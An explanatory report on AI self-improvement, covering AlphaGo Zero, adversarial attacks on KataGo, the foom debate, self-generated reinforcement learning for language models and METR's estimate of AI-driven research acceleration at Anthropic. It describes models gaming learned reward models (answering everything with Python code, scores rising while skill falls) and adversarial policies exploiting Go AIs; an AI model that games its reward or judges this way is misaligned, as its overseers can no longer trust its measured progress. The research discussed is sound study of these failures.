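AlphaGo Zero needed no human games, but it needed a perfect simulator. The rules of Go specified which moves were legal, what position would follow from each and who had won. According to Silver and Schrittwieser's paper, the approach is most directly applicable to games in which one side's gain is the other's loss and both players can see everything. A company that wants to automate management or biology has no such rules from which to build a simulator, and if its simulator is wrong, more training may only make the system better at exploiting the mistakes.

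The simulator also has to be fast and cheap to run. If every training game had been a laboratory experiment lasting an hour, AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million games would have taken 559 years one at a time, or about four and a half months with 1,500 running at once. The experiments would also have used up materials and staff time. In a field that depends on such experiments, spending more can still speed up progress, but by far less per dollar than in Go.

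A clear winner matters just as much. Human players often stop a game of Go before every border is settled and agree on the score, but DeepMind used stricter scoring rules that a computer can apply to any final position. Even so, one win or loss after 200 moves gives little information about which moves were good. KataGo also predicted who would own each point, which helped mainly by showing where on the board a judgement had gone wrong. By contrast, a business plan may take years to succeed or fail, and people may disagree about whether it succeeded.

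In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) hoped that similar techniques would help with structured problems such as protein folding. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 later made a major advance on that problem, but it learned mainly from protein structures that biologists had already measured, because no simulator could reliably check a predicted structure with little computation. Mathematics and programming are more like Go because they offer verifiable rewards.

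The method generalizes well across board games. The same algorithm mastered chess, which has around 10⁴⁷ possible positions, and shogi, which has around 10⁷¹. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, AlphaZero was the first program to be both general and strong. Only its training method was general, since the network that learned chess could not play Go.

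OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, which played video games, did not need all of these conditions. They handled hidden information and did not use a tree search through exact rules. But OpenAI Five needed months of training and extra rewards that people had designed for progress within a game, and AlphaStar needed human examples to get started.

### Beating the champions

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested whether a program that has beaten every strong opponent can still have serious weaknesses. They trained programs solely to beat KataGo. Each attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could use KataGo's network to predict its replies.

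A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first attacker exploited this by getting KataGo to pass while behind under the strict scoring rules. The attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo. A simple rule against passing too early stopped the attack completely.

The second attack was much harder to stop. The attacker led KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Training the attacker took 14% as much computation as training KataGo. The attacker was a poor Go player overall and lost to human amateurs. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the method from the attacker's games and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90%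 of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. Pelrine won even after giving the bot the enormous advantage of nine extra stones at the start.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by adding such positions to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions and trained their own defender through nine rounds of attack and defence. The table combines results from both studies with one result from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI. "Search" is the number of positions KataGo examined before each move. Wang and colleagues judged KataGo much stronger than the best humans when it examined 4,096 positions.

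| Version of KataGo | Attacker | Search | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no training against the ring attack | Original | 4,096 | 97% |
| Same | Original | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023, trained on ring positions | Original | 32 | 0% |
| Same | Retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | New | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same | New | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | New | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Final-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
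| Same | Newly trained, with under 5% of the defender's computation | 512 | 81% |

More search and more defensive training both made KataGo harder to beat, but neither removed the weakness. The defences worked against attacks KataGo had already faced but failed against slight variations, which people found no harder to handle. Tseng and colleagues also replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, a design from image recognition, but the new version also lost to ring attacks.

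They suspect that self-play is part of the cause. If a program only plays opponents that share its blind spots, training never exposes them. AlphaStar's training partly addressed this by including agents trained to find weaknesses in the main ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that such mixed groups may be more robust than pure self-play, though they require more computation. The fast results in Go therefore measure play against ordinary opponents. A developer whose system also had to withstand opponents who look for its weaknesses would have to train it for longer, and nobody knows how much longer.

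### Is AlphaGo Zero evidence for sudden gains in general AI?

AlphaGo Zero reopened a 2008 debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, and the economist Robin Hanson over whether a single AI system could quickly become more capable than the rest of the world combined. They called this event "foom". Yudkowsky thought it could happen, partly because a capable AI might improve itself. Hanson expected slower gains spread across many firms.

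Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, took the program as evidence against Hanson's view, which he understood to be that accumulated knowledge would matter more than an AI's basic design. AlphaGo Zero used none of the Go knowledge that humans had built up over centuries, yet it played better than its predecessors. The argument is good for Go because a player can discover everything they need from the rules. It is weaker for most other fields, since nobody can work out how a cell works or what customers want from a set of rules like that.

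Yudkowsky anticipated that reply. He pointed out that people had the rules of Go too and still took centuries to learn it, and he doubted that AI would be slow to absorb what people have learned about the rest of the world. His doubt is reasonable, but AlphaGo Zero can't settle the question because it never had to learn facts from outside the game.

His second argument was that one laboratory had moved far ahead without buying specialised components from many other companies. DeepMind's system was simple, but it used published ideas and Google's chips. Its lead also didn't last. Within two years ELF OpenGo and KataGo were both superhuman, and KataGo had used fewer than 30 GPUs at a time. This fits Hanson's view better, although a lead of a year or two in general AI might give a laboratory time to do a great deal.

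Yudkowsky's strongest point was that Go programs went from never having beaten a professional in an even game to far beyond human strength in about two years, without any AI redesigning itself. This showed that large, sudden gains in a difficult skill were possible. But the gain was in one skill and followed a large new investment by a rich company. AlphaGo Zero's self-play loop also improved the player but not the learning method, so it is weak evidence about what would happen if an AI could improve its own learning method.

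Hanson replied that computer science has long produced simple tools that outperform people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data. He saw AlphaGo Zero as another such tool and argued that broad abilities would need complicated combinations of many of them. He was right that one narrow success could not show that a single method would be enough for everything. But he gave AlphaGo Zero's success too little weight, because the same basic components, deep networks and reinforcement learning, were already working in image recognition and video games.

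Hanson also estimated that, at past rates of progress, AI with human breadth might take centuries. As of 2026, that estimate looks badly wrong. Language models with fairly simple designs write software, prove theorems and answer questions in almost every field. Yudkowsky later said that even he was surprised by how little complexity such general systems needed.

The development of these models partly supports each side. Simple designs and more computation went much further than Hanson expected. But the models first learned from an enormous amount of human writing, whereas AlphaGo Zero learned without human knowledge of that kind, and several companies have stayed within months of one another. AlphaGo Zero was good evidence that AI can improve very quickly at tasks that are easy to practice and whose results a computer can judge, but weak evidence that one developer would get far ahead of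 all the others.

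## Does self-generated training speed up language models?

Language models can also learn from their own attempts. In mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, this training has produced very large gains within days. The gains have been smaller and less stable when the model also writes the problems or judges the answers. Researchers disagree about whether this training adds new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable.

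### Keeping the answers that work

STaR, a method that Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2022, starts with questions and their final answers. The model writes out its reasoning for each question. The developer discards the attempts that end in a wrong answer, trains the model to imitate the rest, and repeats the process with the improved model. People have to supply the questions and answers but not the reasoning.

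DeepSeek used the same idea on a much larger scale for R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company had an intermediate version of the model answer each question several times and kept only the correct answers. This gave it about 600,000 reasoning examples to train on.

### Eight days of reinforcement learning

Throwing away wrong answers wastes information, because a failed attempt shows what the model should do less often. Reinforcement learning uses both right and wrong answers. DeepSeek tested a pure form of this with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1. The company took a 671-billion-parameter model straight from pre-training and skipped the usual stage of training on worked solutions. At each step, the model answered 32 questions 16 times each. A program rewarded correct final answers, code that passed its tests,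 and use of the requested layout, but the reasoning itself was not graded.

The training method, GRPO, compares each answer with the other answers to the same question. An answer with reward *r* gets an advantage of

*A* = (*r* − mean)/(standard deviation),

where the mean and standard deviation cover all 16 rewards. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn 1, while the others earn 0. Each right answer then has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the model more likely to produce answers with a positive advantage and less likely to produce the others, with limits on how far it can change at once.

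On AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%. (*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), written soon after the release, gives 71.0% for the first figure after training, so DeepSeek seems to have revised it.) The model also began to write longer answers and check its own work. Words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common. Part of the gain came from extra computation for each answer, since accuracy jumped when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length late in training.

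DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training run took about 198 hours, or just over eight days, on 512 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, that is roughly $200,000, not counting the pre-trained model or earlier experiments. The model generated 5.3 million answers during the run. But it trained on about 208,000 questions that it had not written, and its pre-training had already included an enormous amount of human mathematics.

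### Models that set their own problems

Good questions with reliable answers are also scarce, so researchers have tried to make models produce them. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a model writes small programming tasks, and running the code gives the right answer. R-Zero, a related method, isn't limited to code. The model answers each of its own questions several times, and the most common answer counts as correct.

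Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SPICE*, gave the model documents to work from. A single model plays two roles, a Challenger that writes questions and a Reasoner that answers them. One round of training goes like this:

1. The Challenger receives a passage from a collection of 20,000 documents. It writes a question and takes the correct answer from the passage.
2. The Reasoner sees the question but not the passage, and answers eight times.
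3. Each answer earns the Reasoner 1 if it matches the Challenger's and 0 if it doesn't.
4. The Challenger earns the most, also 1, when half the Reasoner's answers are right. A question in the wrong format costs it 0.1.
5. Training updates the model's weights for both roles, and the next round begins.

If *p* is the share of correct answers, the Challenger's reward for a valid question is

exp(−(*p*(1 − *p*) − 0.25)²/0.02).

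The Challenger learned to generate harder questions from the same text. Early in training, it used a passage on the sizes of the Sun and Moon to generate a question whose answer was the Moon's diameter. Later, it generated a problem about an alien moon that exactly covers its star during an eclipse, with the star's distance as the unknown.

### Why half-solved problems teach most

Liu and colleagues use a simpler advantage for SPICE, which is an answer's reward minus the average reward. When all eight answers to a question are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from comparing them. The table shows how much each question contributes with this advantage.

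| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer | Total, ignoring signs | Challenger's reward in SPICE | Challenger's reward in Absolute Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 1 | +0.875 | −0.125 | 1.75 | 0.37 | 0.875 |
| 2 | +0.75 | −0.25 | 3 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| 4 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 6 | +0.25 | −0.75 | 3 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
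| 8 | 0 | – | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |

The total is greatest when the model solves a problem half the time. Absolute Zero gives its highest reward to questions the model almost never solves, which contribute less to the total. When Liu and colleagues used Absolute Zero's reward inside SPICE, the trained model's average score was 40.7, compared with 44.9 with their own reward. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) also found that medium-difficulty problems gave the best average results in all three model settings it tested, when each training method could sample the same number of answers.

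A fixed set of questions therefore becomes less useful as the model improves, because the model learns nothing from questions it always answers correctly. SPICE avoids this because the Challenger improves too. A Reasoner frozen early in training solved 55% of the questions written by a Challenger from the same stage, but only 35% of those written by a later Challenger.

Playing against an equal opponent has the same effect. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game. A model playing a slightly earlier copy of itself won 51–52% of games throughout training. When a model trained against a fixed Google model instead, its win rate rose from zero to 62.5%, but its reasoning improved less because it learned to exploit that one opponent.

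### What the smaller studies gained

Most of this research uses small models that a university can afford to train. All the studies in the table start from Qwen3-4B-Base, an Alibaba model with 4 billion parameters. Each score is an average over several tests, mostly of mathematics. The tests differ between studies, so scores are comparable only within a row, except that the first three rows can be compared with each other because they come from Liu and colleagues' own runs for the SPICE paper. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes R-Few, a version of R-Zero that uses some human examples. The last row is from *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues, 2026).

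| Method | Training material | Amount of training | Before | After | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Zero | Its own questions and most common answers | – | 35.8 | 39.5 | – |
| Absolute Zero | Its own programming tasks | – | 35.8 | 40.7 | – |
| SPICE | Its own questions about 20,000 documents | 640 rounds of 128 documents | 35.8 | 44.9 | 43.0 when a fixed, larger model wrote the questions |
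| SPIRAL | Three games against itself | 400 steps on 8 H100 chips | 34.0 | 44.5 | 39.7 after imitating 25,000 expert games |
| R-Few | Its own questions and about 11,600 human examples | 100 steps for the solver | 41.9 | 50.7 | 54.3 for a model trained on 232,000 human examples |
| Self-Play Search Distillation | About 15,600 records from game-playing programs | 1,000 steps on one H200 chip | 24.1 | 36.6 | 33.9 with records from a simple rule-following program |

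Gains of 4 to 12 points are impressive for so little computation, but some of them come from drawing out what the model already knew. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 72.6% on a set of school word problems before training, and between 89% and 93% after training with each method that Liu and colleagues tried for SPICE. Since such different methods had nearly the same effect, part of the gain probably comes from the model learning to lay out its reasoning and give an answer in the right form.

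Molfetta and colleagues found similar evidence. They trained programs resembling AlphaZero on four board games, turned the programs' searches into written reasoning, and trained language models on it. Scores on six mathematics tests rose by 12.5 points. When the training data came from a simple program that follows fixed rules and doesn't search, scores still rose by 9.8 points, so more than three-quarters of the gain didn't require search.

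Models that had already learned to reason gained much less. SPIRAL raised the average score of a model distilled from R1 by 1.4 points, from 60.4 to 61.8. In Molfetta and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-8B gained 0.1 points in mathematics when it reasoned before answering, and Llama-3.1-8B lost 0.3. Every frontier model has already had extensive reasoning training, so the gains on base models are weak evidence of how much these methods would speed up progress at the frontier.

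Self-play can also work when there is no right answer to check responses against. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.2-3B write its own instructions and follow them, while a separate reward model scored the responses. The trained model won 40.6% of comparisons with the original, and a model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on existing instructions won 40.9%. Self-play didn't need those instructions, but it still relied on the judgement built into the reward model.

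### When the gains stop

R-Zero improves for three or four rounds and then gets worse. The SPICE paper (Liu et al.) reports that the accuracy of R-Zero's majority answers falls from 79% to 63%. At that point, R-Zero rewards the wrong answer on more than a third of its questions. Training on those mistakes makes the model more likely to repeat them, so the next majority answers can be even less accurate.

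The questions deteriorate as well. Yu and colleagues measured the variety of R-Zero's wording and found that it fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 training steps. The measure then recovered, but only because the questions had become extremely long. Length was also the main reason the questions were harder, so the model could earn its reward without writing questions that needed better reasoning.

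Other systems fail in different ways. Without a correction for the advantage that one side may have in a game, SPIRAL's model stopped writing out its reasoning within about 200 steps and gave almost nothing but moves. In some of Kuba and colleagues' early runs, the model answered most requests with Python code, even when no one had asked for a program, because the reward model gave such answers high scores. They stopped this by adding a second score for general quality, and found that training could then continue more or less indefinitely, though they don't show that the model would keep improving for that long.

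Self-generated training works better with outside information. In a separate test of SPICE, the model's score rose from 35.8 to 43.9 with documents and to 40.7 without them, so about three-fifths of the improvement didn't depend on the documents. The documents supplied facts that the Reasoner might not know and answers that the Challenger hadn't made up.

Adding a small amount of human data also improves results. In R-Few, Yu and colleagues showed the Challenger up to five human-written examples at a time and mixed the same examples into the Solver's training. With Qwen3-8B-Base, the average score was 53.7 for R-Zero, 55.1 for R-Few with 1% of a set of 232,000 examples, and 56.7 with 5%. A model trained on the whole set scored 56.0. But with the 4-billion-parameter model, R-Few with 5% of the data was still 3.6 points behind training on the whole set. Yu and colleagues say their method delays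 the plateau, a more modest claim than continuous self-improvement.

### New ability or more reliable ability?

Suppose a model answers a question correctly once in 20 attempts, and training raises this to 18 in 20. The model is far more useful, but it could already solve the problem. If reinforcement learning only improves reliability in this way, its gains will run out once the model reliably does everything it could previously do occasionally. To improve the model further, the developer will then need more pre-training or a stronger model to copy. If reinforcement learning also adds new abilities, a developer could keep improving its models with little more than additional chips.

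Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with a measure called pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. With a large *k*, the measure shows which problems are within the model's reach at all. An invented example with two problems shows how the two can move in opposite directions:

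| | Chance of solving problem A | Chance of solving problem B | Pass@1 | Pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 5% | 5% | 99% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. In one training run, the share of problems solved with one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems within 128 attempts than its trained version.

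Lucky guesses could produce the same result, since a model that tries 128 times may hit the right answer by accident. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On one test, the base model had solved 25 of these, and for 24 of them at least one attempt contained valid reasoning. They also found that the base model would have been quite likely to write the trained model's solutions. By contrast, a model trained by distillation on R1's answers did better than its base model at every *k*, so it had learned something new from R1.

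Reinforcement learning could still improve language models a great deal, even if it can only make them more reliable. For each of the six training methods Yue and colleagues compared, the trained model's accuracy on a single attempt was still more than 40 points below what the base model could reach in 256 attempts.

### The replies to Yue

Some of the replies tested other models and tasks. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reproduced the crossover on AIME with a 7-billion-parameter model, but with 32 billion parameters the trained model stayed ahead at every *k*. On logic puzzles that were probably rarer in the pre-training data, training expanded the range of problems that models of both sizes could solve. Researchers also claimed that ProRL, a recipe that trains for longer on a wider range of tasks, expanded what a model can do.

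*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked results on individual problems instead of the average. During training, the model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but lost the ability to solve others that the base model had solved. Pass@256 can therefore fall even when the model learns to solve new problems. Training only on problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult tests.

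The clearest gains came from an agent that takes many actions. *KARL* (2026) trained a model to find information and answer questions with it. After three rounds of training, the model's best result in two attempts beat the base model's best in sixteen. Sixteen is a low limit, since the base models in Yue and colleagues' tests overtook the trained ones only after more attempts than that. But the trained agent also solved some problems that the base model had failed every time.

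Other work from 2026 supports Yue. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) found that training mostly strengthens ways of reasoning that dominate from its earliest stages. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a practical test in which the base model solved 20 of 30 problems in 64 attempts and the trained model solved 19. The developers cancelled a longer run as a result. A difference of one problem in 30 is weak evidence that training narrowed the model's reach. It does suggest that this recipe hadn't widened it, but the developers hadn't tried ProRL's recipe.

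The dispute is partly about what counts as a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning improves simple skills until the model can combine them into solutions it couldn't produce before. Suppose a problem takes five steps and the model gets each one right 10% of the time. It solves the problem about once in 100,000 attempts, so 256 attempts would almost certainly fail. If practice on easier problems raises each step to 90%, the model solves the problem 59% of the time. By Yue's measure this is a new ability, although the model could already sometimes perform each step.

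Still, a reward for correct answers can't teach a model anything if it never produces one, as the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains. The survey concludes that training may unlock new behaviour near the edge of what a model can do, and otherwise mostly makes it more reliable. That seems the best reading of the evidence so far. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) cites rewarding partial progress as one way to teach a model that never answers correctly.

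More computing power also raises the limit. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts on average, it has a 0.16% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts, but a 63% chance in 10,000. A developer with more chips can find and reinforce rarer solutions, as long as a computer can check them.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. The problem is whether a smooth flow can develop infinite speeds under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026) that about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to prove that it can, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. A computer has checked the proof. If all the agents worked the whole time, they did about 100 years of single-agent work.

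These figures cover the search for the proof, not how OpenAI trained the model that carried it out. They don't show how much of the model's ability came from human mathematics, verifiable rewards or problems it set itself. DeepSeek has published the number of training steps, the rewards and the cost for R1-Zero. Crediting the proof to any one of these methods would require a comparable account of OpenAI's model.

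The origin of the proof's method is also disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI adopted it after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies seeing that work. If Buckmaster is right, the proof is weaker evidence of what AI can discover without human guidance, though still extraordinary. According to Terence Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (2026), Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof in November for the harder case with no outside force, also with a great deal of help from AI.

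A result like this doesn't refute Yue and colleagues, because they compared trained models with their base models, not with people. A base model may be able to combine known ideas in a way that no mathematician has tried, even if it rarely succeeds. When thousands of agents make attempts and a reliable proof checker tests them, only one attempt has to succeed. Where a computer can check the result, a developer can use abilities that are far too unreliable for ordinary customers.

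### Why checkable fields move faster

A verifiable reward is easy to compute and hard to exploit. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models when it trained R1-Zero because it had seen models exploit them during long runs. It did use them to make R1 more helpful, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. In one test, the reward model's score kept rising while the model being trained got worse at competitive programming.

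The table compares R1 with DeepSeek-V3, the company's earlier chat model, which started from the same pre-trained network.

| Test | What decides the score | DeepSeek-V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | Exact answer | 39.2% | 79.8% |
| CNMO 2024, competition mathematics | Exact answer | 43.2% | 78.8% |
| LiveCodeBench, short programs | Automatic tests | 36.2% | 65.9% |
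| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | Automatic tests | 42.0% | 49.2% |
| SimpleQA, obscure facts | Known answer | 24.9% | 30.1% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, open-ended requests | Another AI's preference | 70.0% | 87.6% |

The largest gains were in mathematics and short programs. CNMO 2024 is a useful test because its problems appeared after DeepSeek-V3's training data ended, so the model can't have memorised them. But an automatic check wasn't enough by itself to produce large gains. Software repairs can also be checked with tests, yet R1 improved by only 7 points on them, which *DeepSeek-R1* attributes to a shortage of suitable training tasks. Questions about obscure facts have definite answers too, but reasoning can't supply a date that the model never learned.

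The gain on open-ended requests shows that progress doesn't require a perfect way to check answers. But that gain is harder to interpret because an AI judged the answers, and a model can learn to score well with an AI judge without becoming more useful. Researchers are also extending checks to new fields. SPICE takes its answers from documents. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains search agents that match or beat strong systems trained on human-written questions, and *LongZero* (2026) applies the approach to reasoning over long texts.

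Skills learned in one field carry over to others to some extent. Yu and colleagues found that human examples from a subject helped most in that subject, although mathematics examples helped more widely. A company racing its competitors therefore has good reason to use its chips first for mathematics and programming, where more computing power most reliably leads to progress. Programming is also a large part of the work of building the next AI model.

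## How much is AI speeding up its own development?

AI models now do a good part of the work of building new ones. They write and debug the software that runs training, set up experiments and help researchers interpret the results. A company's staff can use each better model to develop the next, which may then arrive sooner and be even more useful. People in the industry call this recursive self-improvement. The term covers training on self-generated data and everything researchers and engineers do around the training.

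AI research acceleration is how many times faster AI progress is with help from AI systems than without it. If the value is 2, a company makes as much progress in one year as it would in two years without AI's help.

### Why progress speeds up less than researchers do

Suppose a research project takes ten weeks. Staff spend five of them writing code and studying results, and experiments run or wait for free chips during the other five. If AI makes the staff's part ten times as fast, that part takes half a week and the project takes five and a half weeks, which is only 1.8 times as fast as before. Even if the staff's part took no time, the project would still take five weeks.

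Real researchers can do better than this by using the time they save to get more out of their chips. They can design a smaller experiment, find a bug before an expensive run begins, or stop a hopeless run early. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) accounts for this with a formula in which research output is proportional to the square root of labour times computing power. Ten times as much labour on the same chips then produces 3.2 times as much research.

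Faster research also speeds up only part of AI progress, because training compute keeps growing at its own rate. To double the overall pace, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast if they account for half of all progress, or 2.5 times as fast if they account for two-thirds. Cotra takes a range of two to three times and squares it to estimate that researchers must work roughly four to nine times as fast for progress to double. Because researchers find the easiest ideas first, Cotra thinks they may now need to work about ten times as fast.

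### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on the size of the effect is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff were at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October and together did as much work as two or three full-time employees. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. They saw scores for unreleased models but did not test those models themselves.

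Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, where someone can state the goal clearly and grade the result. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the real figure were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capability index. METR estimates that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. With other assumptions, such as a different distribution of difficulty among the test tasks, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

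The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. The difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its progress before late 2025 was unusually slow, either of which would make the later rise look too steep. Another possible reason is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the estimate was about 1.7 before METR added the newest unreleased models, which raised it. The released models alone could suggest a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and little other change in pace, but the unreleased models make a lasting change more plausible.

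METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025. If Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled, AI accounts for 80% of the increase, and without AI the company would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace. Its AI research acceleration is therefore 2/1.2, or about 1.7. If the overall pace is instead 1.3 or 3 times the old one, the same 80% share gives an AI research acceleration of about 1.2 or 2.1, respectively.

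### The evidence Anthropic withheld

Readers can't check the 80% figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had used its right to redact.

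Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, publicly agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. This concern is plausible because rivals copy methods quickly once they know what works. Competition therefore makes the acceleration harder for outsiders to measure.

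METR took no payment for the work apart from free use of Anthropic's models. It disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capability and safety before METR had reached a conclusion on that question. None of this shows that the estimate is wrong, but METR says that readers have to rely on its judgement more than it would like.

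The private version of Anthropic's August report was also less certain than the public one. In public, the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. According to Brinsa, the company's central estimate in the private version was just below two times, and it considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one indicator in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

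In Anthropic's policy, some promises to delay development depend on that threshold. By Cotra's account of the July version, crossing it requires progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI must plausibly be the cause. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, believes Anthropic has crossed the threshold. In its stock market filing, Anthropic said only that it might do so imminently.

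### A late start instead of a loop?

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, suggests that Anthropic may have accelerated because it learned to do large-scale reinforcement learning, as OpenAI had earlier, rather than because AI was helping with research. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. If AI's help with research had caused a further doubling, the frontier should now be moving four times as fast as it did originally, but each company's pace has doubled only once.

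This fits METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025. It conflicts with METR's view that AI has since become the main cause, and most of the evidence for that second view is redacted. Progress from a new training method can also run out, and if it has, AI's help might have kept the faster pace going. The public data is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

Epoch AI compared how well several curves predicted data they had not been fitted to. One curve was a hyperbola, whose growth keeps speeding up, as progress would if a strong feedback loop were driving it. On the three measures that showed acceleration, a pair of straight lines predicted best, which looks more like a single change of pace. However, a hyperbola is hard to tell from a straight line in its early stages, and the public record didn't include the newest internal models.

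METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked for acceleration in public records of discoveries. By August 2026 the pace had clearly changed in mathematics and in finding software vulnerabilities. But METR found no appreciable acceleration in records for efficiency on fixed computing tasks. These included two machine learning tasks, nanoGPT and CIFAR-10, where language models had contributed to the records. METR called this something of a puzzle, because other researchers had used a simple model to beat the best known results on five optimisation problems at trivial expense. These public contests are much smaller than a frontier laboratory's research, but an AI should be able to test its ideas easily in them.

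### Faster code and faster progress

Anthropic's figures for individual tasks are far higher than its figure for overall progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the second-quarter figures for code, and Tom's Hardware gives the figures for training code. The third-quarter figure is from Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). The staff estimate comes from informal polls that METR cites.

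| What Anthropic or METR measured | Date | Compared with | Times as much or as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code per engineer | April–June 2026 | 2021–2025 | 8 |
| Code per engineer | July–September 2026 | 2024 | More than 45 |
| Speed of training code after an AI improved it | April 2026 | The original code | About 52 |
| Staff's speed at their own work, as they estimate it | October 2026 | Working without AI | About 12 |
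| Rise in the capability index | Since October 2025 | Earlier rate | 1.9 |

Anthropic says its eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain, because it counts lines of code regardless of their quality. AI also makes it easy to write code that nobody would have bothered with before, some of which is useful. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program, and now try far more ideas. Another said that hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up.

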